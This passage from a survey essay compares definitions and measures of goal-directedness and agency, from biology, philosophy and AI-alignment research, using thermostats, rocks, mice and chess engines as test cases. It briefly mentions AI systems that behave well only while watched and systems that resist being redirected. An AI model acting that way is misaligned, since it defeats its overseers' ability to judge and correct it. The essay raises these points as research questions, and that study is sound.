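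The explanation test was also less favourable to Kosoy's definition than the reviewers' conclusion suggests. A goal that explains a policy well should make the policy easy to describe, but her formula sets only a minimum length for the description. The reviewers noticed this and thought people needed to explore the definition further before judging it.

### Three conditions for agency

Biologists and cognitive scientists have drawn up lists with quite different contents. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), started from existing definitions of an agent. They complained that most of these definitions used words such as "action", "perception" and "goal" without explaining them. They identified a common core, which was that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derived three conditions:

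- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by producing and maintaining its own organisation.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity.** The interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

They tested the conditions on five cases of their own:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
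|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to state. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did for purposeful behaviour, would exclude the flight of a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements. Statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings might not distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity controls nearly all of both descents.

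Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker condition, that an agent can sometimes change the terms on which it interacts with its environment. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, they write:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

In the first two equations, the agent and its environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions that govern this interaction, such as whether there is solid ground under the diver's feet. The third equation expresses the asymmetry, which is that the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. For example, the diver's muscles take her off the ledge, after which she falls as any other object would.

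The normativity requirement excludes the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease, because she is their source but the tremors don't succeed or fail at anything. It also excludes the motion of planets, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature. For the simplest agents, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, and the norms come from what the organism needs to survive.

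Under this definition, the verdicts are almost the opposite of those in the alignment literature. A bacterium qualifies, although it detects only a sequence of changes in the concentration of a chemical, which leaves little room for foresight. A tree should qualify too, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that any living system that has to regulate its exchanges with its environment is an agent. Flint, by contrast, denied that his tree was a goal-directed agent. The chess engine is much better than a bacterium at adapting its plans to an end, but it fails because its standard of success comes from the people who wrote it and it doesn't maintain itself.

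The five tests and the three conditions partly answer different questions. The conditions are for agency, and a chess engine could have a goal without being an agent in this sense. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for agents that aren't alive, and for norms that people acquire from their culture. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat a particular goal as a temporary pattern towards which an organism's movements and perceptions tend. Chains of means and ends link this pattern to the upkeep of the organism's whole organisation. Reaching for a cup could then have its own goal, even though survival doesn't depend on that cup.

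Biologists don't always mean the same thing by "goal". Okasha distinguishes three biological contexts in which they attribute goals. Two of these are the mid-twentieth-century debate about why living things in general seem goal-directed and the debate about which animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A requirement that excludes plants would be unsuitable for the first debate, because plants are among the things it tries to explain, but might be reasonable in the second.

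### Properties that can be proved

MacDermott and colleagues chose requirements they could prove a formula satisfies. The reviewers had no requirements equivalent to MEG's fixed limits or its independence from the units of utility, because most of the ideas they were judging produced no numbers. MEG's third property, that a system scores zero for anything it can't influence, resembles Hoagy's restriction on utility functions.

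MEG does well on efficiency if efficiency means getting close to the best possible result. In a CliffWorld experiment, MacDermott and colleagues replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of an optimal agent's moves with random ones. The agent's MEG score fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose.

The adaptation test is harder for MEG. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because that move may take them to different parts of the grid. MEG measures only how each policy behaves in the places it reaches, not what it would have done in the other's position. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. MEG meets all of their own requirements but not this one, which almost everybody else accepts.

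### Newer lists

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems by the complexity of their goals. Something without a goal is at level zero and isn't an agent. The levels above zero cover, in order, systems that pursue one goal fairly directly, systems that need a more complicated sequence of actions, and systems that break a goal into subgoals. A thermostat might reach the first level above zero, since the low levels include goals with simple feedback loops and highly predictable responses.

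One of its suggested measures of complexity is the length of the shortest description of the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the restriction to simple goals, since winning at chess is easy to describe, while Shah's utility function for a robot that twitches in no pattern is very long. Complexity may be useful for comparing systems that have goals, but it can't help decide whether the twitching robot has one.

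The requirements in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) overlap with three of the five tests. Resilience and adaptation correspond roughly to coping with a changed environment, and execution to competence. The compendium also describes Chiappetta and Mahari's test of intentionality, which is based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Their test covers purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and foresight is roughly similar to the long timescale.

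Chiappetta and Mahari also add a requirement that the 2021 review lacks. A system gets a high score for purpose only if it keeps its goal when the situation is ambiguous and resists attempts to redirect it. This makes sense for judging whether someone formed an intention and stuck to it, but it could lower the score of a chess program that switches to losing as soon as its user asks, even though the program pursues either goal equally well. The scores are meant to set thresholds for managing risk, and a system that resists redirection may well need more supervision whether or not it is more goal-directed.

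*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with an examination of internal representations. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* had already adapted four of the five tests to consider a system's internals. It requires a fairly compact part of the system that represents the goal, and a process that can achieve that goal in many environments. The chess engine easily meets both requirements. The post does not settle how far stored rules of thumb could replace such a process. The tablebase shows that, for a fixed set of chess positions, stored results can replace almost all of the process.

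### What the requirements are for

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the 2021 review arrived at its tests. He would rather look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If no such definition exists, he wrote, that is good news, because the arguments are wrong. Shah thought the five properties might be useful in the search for definitions, but like Kokotajlo, he would finally choose the definition that made the argument about risk work best.

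Shimi answered that it would be extremely hard to show directly that no definition could make the arguments work. People who talk about goal-directedness seem to have a cluster of similar ideas in mind, and he wanted to make that cluster precise before checking whether the arguments held. He admitted that this was a bet, and predicted that the arguments would work. Kokotajlo replied that if they failed on Shimi's definition, he still wouldn't be satisfied until someone had tried hard to find a definition that made them work.

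Shimi had also tried starting from the arguments. He examined Steve Omohundro's claim that AI systems with very different goals would all try to improve themselves, and found it assumed that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal. Omohundro's other arguments relied on the same property, which was what Shimi was trying to define. He concluded that the arguments couldn't replace the intuitions.

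The arguments therefore don't provide a ready-made definition, but they can help choose between requirements. Someone assessing how dangerous a machine is has good reason to require far-sightedness, even though psychologists don't. She may also drop the explanation test, as Shah would, because many harmless things are easy to explain by goals. Kokotajlo worried that testing definitions against intuitions first could rule out one that worked well for the arguments. Shimi agreed that such a definition would be fine, which left little of the original disagreement.

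Ngo doubted that the two approaches were ever distinct. He argued that intuitions about people may leave out much that matters in advanced AI, while intuitions about superintelligent machines already involve the arguments about risk. He compared agency to concepts such as "table" and "democracy", which also lack exact definitions. He recommended treating it as a loose cluster of traits and working out which were worth including. Shimi accepted this but still expected to find a core idea that people could adapt to particular uses.

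Ngo also thought a definition should predict whether a system will have goals at all, based on how people plan to train it. He thought this mattered more than predicting what a system will do next from its past behaviour, for three reasons. Nobody had yet built the very advanced systems that the arguments were about. A deceptive system might behave well while people were watching. And if a system turned out to have dangerous goals, its developers would need to know which part of the training to change.

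Shimi wanted to define goal-directedness first and then study how training produces it. He thought a good definition would let researchers look for goals inside a system without relying on its behaviour, which would help when a system is deceptive. Ngo replied that the two tasks have to be done together, with people adjusting the definition as they find new examples. He also wanted the examples to be systems that someone could actually build, which would exclude Block's machine.

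Ngo's requirement counts against both of the approaches the reviewers preferred. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues needs a record of behaviour, and Kosoy's formula needs a policy to measure, so neither can be applied to a system that exists only as a training plan. Hubinger and colleagues come closer to meeting the requirement. They argue that training that favours simple models will tend to produce models that search for good actions, because a search can take less code than a long list of responses. A developer could use that argument before training starts, but only to predict that the system will search. The system may still not act on the results of its search, as with the chess networks.

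## Whether the verdicts depend on the observer

Two engineers can study a thermostat's wiring diagram and a year of its records, agree on everything it will do next winter, and still disagree about whether it has a goal. One of them may be mistaken, or there may be no further fact to be right about and they differ only in how they describe the thermostat.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend something close to the second possibility. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that measuring it requires a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, separate having a goal from adapting to it to get four conditions, and argue that each depends on a choice.

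### Four choices

Anyone who asks whether a system is an agent has to say where the system ends. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of her depending on how she uses it. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Even the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

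An agent must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its flight, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that in *Discovering Agents* this verdict depends on which variables the researcher includes in the causal model.

The third condition is having a goal. Abel and colleagues say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be understood as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A rock could likewise have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame and call the choice of principle arbitrary.

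Finally, an agent has to adapt. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 22 adapts if any change in output counts. If only a change in its rule counts, it doesn't adapt, because it always turns the heating on at 18 degrees.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because the conditions for agency depend on it. They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not formally define a frame, prove the claim or settle how to choose a frame, and they leave all three to later work.

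### From a choice to an arbitrary choice

The verdicts almost certainly require choices, but that doesn't mean every choice is equally good. Someone measuring the distance between two cities must choose between miles and kilometres, and between the road and a straight line, but Edinburgh is further from London than Oxford is however they measure it.

The boundary gives the weakest support for calling the choice arbitrary, because moving it changes which system the verdict is about. If a thermostat has no goal but a thermostat and boiler together have one, the two verdicts don't conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

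Evidence can also count against a choice of variables. If a researcher's model leaves out the temperature sensor, the thermostat seems to switch by itself, but warming the sensor by hand shows that the switch responds to temperature. Some choices pass such checks equally well, such as describing a thermostat by its switch positions or by its daily hours of heating.

An experimenter can tell the broken thermostat from a working one by turning the dial to 22, because the broken one still outputs 20. "It wants the room to be at 20°" predicts this, but so does "it always outputs 20", which is simpler. Abel and colleagues could answer that preferring the simpler description is itself a choice. It is, but people have a general reason for it, which is that the longer description takes more work and predicts nothing more.

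The broken thermostat is also hard to reconcile with the claim about adaptation. Its output never changes, so an observer has no changes to count as adaptation, however generous her standard. It would then lack agency in every frame, because agency requires all four conditions. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that they take to cover all policies, so they may have a wider standard in mind, but they don't apply it to this case.

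Comparing a rock with a chess engine under the same choices is a better test of whether those choices are arbitrary. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint, also defines agents relative to choices such as a time horizon. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect" and compares systems only under matched choices.

Internal search, Flint's optimizing systems, Kosoy's measure, Orseau and colleagues' method and Ngo's six traits all rank the engine above the rock. A definition that accepts any utility function ranks both at the top, and Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions rank both at the bottom. MEG can give the rock a higher score if the rock has more options, because the maximum score grows with the number of options. A rock with 1,000 possible places to go scores 6.9 for staying put, while an engine with 30 legal moves can score at most 3.4 for one move. If both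 have 30 options and the observer may pick any goal, both can reach the same maximum. None of these definitions ranks the rock higher when the number of options is equal.

This agreement would mean little if people had simply rejected every definition that ranked rocks too high, and some did test their definitions on rocks. But the requirement that a goal should help with prediction has independent support, because it works well for people and animals.

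The definitions disagree about harder pairs. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions rank a bacterium above a chess engine, while a definition that requires planning would reverse the order. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the related point that the intentional stance's verdicts may vary with the level of agency an observer has in mind. For such pairs, the observer's choice of definition decides the ranking, though she may have a good reason for that choice, such as wanting to know which system will make plans.

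### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Abel and colleagues in concluding that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively at all, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. They use the stone and the black hole as part of their case, but their more general argument concerns *granularity*, or how finely an observer specifies a goal.

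A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. However precisely one observer states the goal, another can add a condition that the mouse's behaviour also satisfies. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell the two versions apart without precise definitions, which they think would be impractical outside toy examples.

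Experiments can test some of these differences. Suppose a mouse can go to three places and always goes to the one with a piece of Cheddar. "It wants Cheddar" and "it wants cheese" both get an MEG score of log 3, or 1.10. The experimenter then adds Brie in the second place and leaves the third empty. If the mouse goes to each cheese half the time, "it wants cheese" scores 0.41 and "it wants Cheddar" scores 0.06. To test whether the mouse is just hungry, the experimenter could feed it something else first.

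Other disagreements between observers may have no right answer. If a mouse can't distinguish Cheddar made on a Tuesday from Cheddar made on a Wednesday, no fact about the mouse determines which it prefers. The exact content of its goal is therefore indefinite, but that is no reason to doubt that the mouse is more goal-directed than a stone.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents influence one another. In their example, two mice compete for cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to model the other's model of it, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But a quantity can be real even if it is too hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it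 is absent.

Even given their conclusion about fit, once two researchers have agreed on a model of the mouse and a goal, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For judging safety, they would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what goals the systems have.

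### Looking for goals inside a network

Looking inside a system might seem to avoid the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of this approach comes from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, whose definition begins with three ways of producing a policy:

- choose its actions at random
- give every state or move a random reward, then find a policy that earns a high total
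- give rewards to only a few states or moves, then find a policy that earns a high total

Xu and Rivera assume that each method tends to produce more goal-directed policies than the one before. They score a policy by how many times more likely it is to come from the more goal-directed of two methods than from the other, and train a classifier to estimate this. If the classifier gives an 80 per cent chance that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

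The first test of the classifier used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, because policies made to earn rewards tended to do so less. A rock always stays put, so the classifier would presumably give it a low score. It might also give a low score to a sentry who refuses to leave his post, even though he is pursuing a goal by staying there.

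In a simulated taxi game, the classifiers could distinguish policies trained on a few rewards from policies trained on many, but tests on other kinds of policy were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the scores stayed about the same.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another from its errors on every token. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two by their internal activations, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier rated the model that had learned from one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by the one that had learned from ten tokens and the one that had learned from all of them.

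The classifier therefore detected a difference in training that carried over to new problems, but this doesn't show that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera admit that it is hard to establish the right answers to check such a classifier against. They also say that their definition fits the intentional stance, so they don't claim to have found goals that exist independently of an observer.

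Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that classifiers of this kind can find goals. Two systems might seek cheese by different internal processes, so a classifier that recognised the goal in one could miss it in the other. A mouse might also be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on its surroundings, so examining its brain would not be enough to identify the goal.

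To test the approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and had another classifier predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations (the values a network computes as it runs) rather than raw weights. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, so a classifier may fail to identify the task from the weights even if the activations would reveal it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been at fault, although they tried both a linear and a non-linear one.

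### Agency as a mechanical fact

Filan holds the opposite view. Looking back on his bottle cap post, he wrote that his research rests on the idea that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. If he is right, the engineers' wiring diagram contains enough information to determine whether the system is an agent, even if neither engineer finds it useful to talk about goals.

One reader of the post claimed that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. The reader argued that bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, split, merge and die, much as bacteria do, but don't seem like agents because we know how they work and can make more whenever we like. If we understood bacteria equally well, they might stop seeming like agents too.

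Filan replied with the example of UCB, an algorithm that chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It takes each machine's average payoff so far, adds a bonus that is larger for machines it has seldom tried, and plays the machine with the highest total. Filan said that even if he understood such a system down to the physical level and could reproduce it at will, it would still seem to him to be optimising. This is a good reply to the reader because knowing the rule makes it clearer that the algorithm is a method for finding high payoffs.

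The example doesn't supply a definition, however. Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one that avoided his counterexamples and let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimiser. Internal search is the nearest candidate, but nobody can yet apply it reliably to a trained network. There may still be a fact to define, since people could tell hot water from cold long before anyone could say what temperature was. But until someone produces the definition, nobody can use Filan's view to reach a verdict on the thermostat.

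### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Dennett (1991) takes a position between these two in *Real Patterns*. His simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots that form black and white bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender could instead give the rule for drawing the bars and list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes far fewer than 900 bits. The saving shrinks as more dots go wrong, and disappears when the picture is pure noise. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

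He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, so it could play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that included such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone could predict its next chess move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If they realised that it was playing chess, they could look for a good move instead, and that shortcut would be available even if nobody ever discovered it.

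Dennett nevertheless leaves some choices to the observer. He imagines Brown and Jones, who ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. They sometimes disagree about important things, but both do much better than chance over the long run, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve his own predictions. Dennett thinks there could then be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Some interpretations are still better than others. Astrologers also see patterns in events, but Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

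A rock passes Dennett's test for a real pattern, because "it wants to stay here" is much shorter than an hourly record of where the rock was all year. So to deny that the rock has a goal, Dennett still needs the argument he used for the lectern.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation of any system that clearly has the pattern. This helps rule out a different trick, reading a game of chess into the vibrations of a rock's atoms. Matching vibrations to moves would require an enormous codebook, and the moves would have been chosen by whoever wrote it.

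### What McGregor and colleagues leave to the observer

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, separate the observer's choices from the facts more exactly. They describe a system only by its outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. An observer then attributes to the system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The attribution is *permissible* if no other behaviour would have a better chance of bringing about success at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents the system's supposed beliefs, so it needn't resemble the real one.

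The observer chooses whether to describe a system in this way and, if several attributions are permissible, which one to use. Which attributions are permissible follows mathematically from the system's behaviour. For example, a working thermostat heats cold rooms, so the observer can't say it believes that heating a cold room would ruin its only chance of success.

A system might already have succeeded without knowing it, which has an odd effect on how its supposed beliefs change. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded, in which case only action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't succeeded, only action B can bring success. The system should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can keep any permissible attribution up to date by accounting for what the system has sensed and done and assuming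 that it hasn't yet succeeded. This updating rule can fail for systems with limited memory.

They also proved that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and that a behaviour is the *only* best one for some attribution exactly when it is deterministic. An observer can suppose that any deterministic system believes that doing anything other than what it does would make success impossible, so the broken thermostat passes as easily as a working one.

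If a rock has only one possible output, no alternative could do better, so every goal attribution is permissible. A thermostat's behaviour rules some out. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it does depend on the modeller giving the rock only one output. If the modeller lets the rock roll left or right, its behaviour rules out some attributions too.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour in the way Orseau and colleagues proposed. Orseau and colleagues could reply that their method penalises long descriptions, and that when a system's behaviour is complicated, a description of the belief that it must act exactly as it does is at least as long as a description of the behaviour itself. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't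 yet use their framework to determine which permissible attributions are better or more natural, but they suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

### What each side would have to show

To support their claim about thermostats, Abel and colleagues would have to show that no evidence or purpose favours either the agent description or the device description. It isn't enough that the two lead to different verdicts. Their claim is plausible if someone only wants to predict when a thermostat in an ordinary house will click, but not if they want to know what will happen after an electrician rewires the heater, because the two descriptions can then lead to different predictions.

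Filan would have to name a feature of the thermostat's workings that settles whether it has a goal, so that two people with the same diagram would independently reach the same verdict. He would also have to explain why that feature amounts to having a goal. The diagram shows a stored set point but no routine for checking whether the heating worked, so the verdict depends on whether a set point is enough or the checking routine is also necessary. Choosing between these features looks like the kind of commitment that Abel and colleagues have in mind.

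Everyone agrees that some goal fits a rock's behaviour, but those who think the verdict depends on the observer would also have to find a frame in which the goal is useful, for instance because it predicts where the rock will go after a kick more accurately than mechanics does, or with less computation. Filan has less to prove, since he needs only a feature that goal-directed systems have and rocks lack. A rock has no sensor, no stored target and no way of comparing options, so he can exclude it without first deciding which of these matters.
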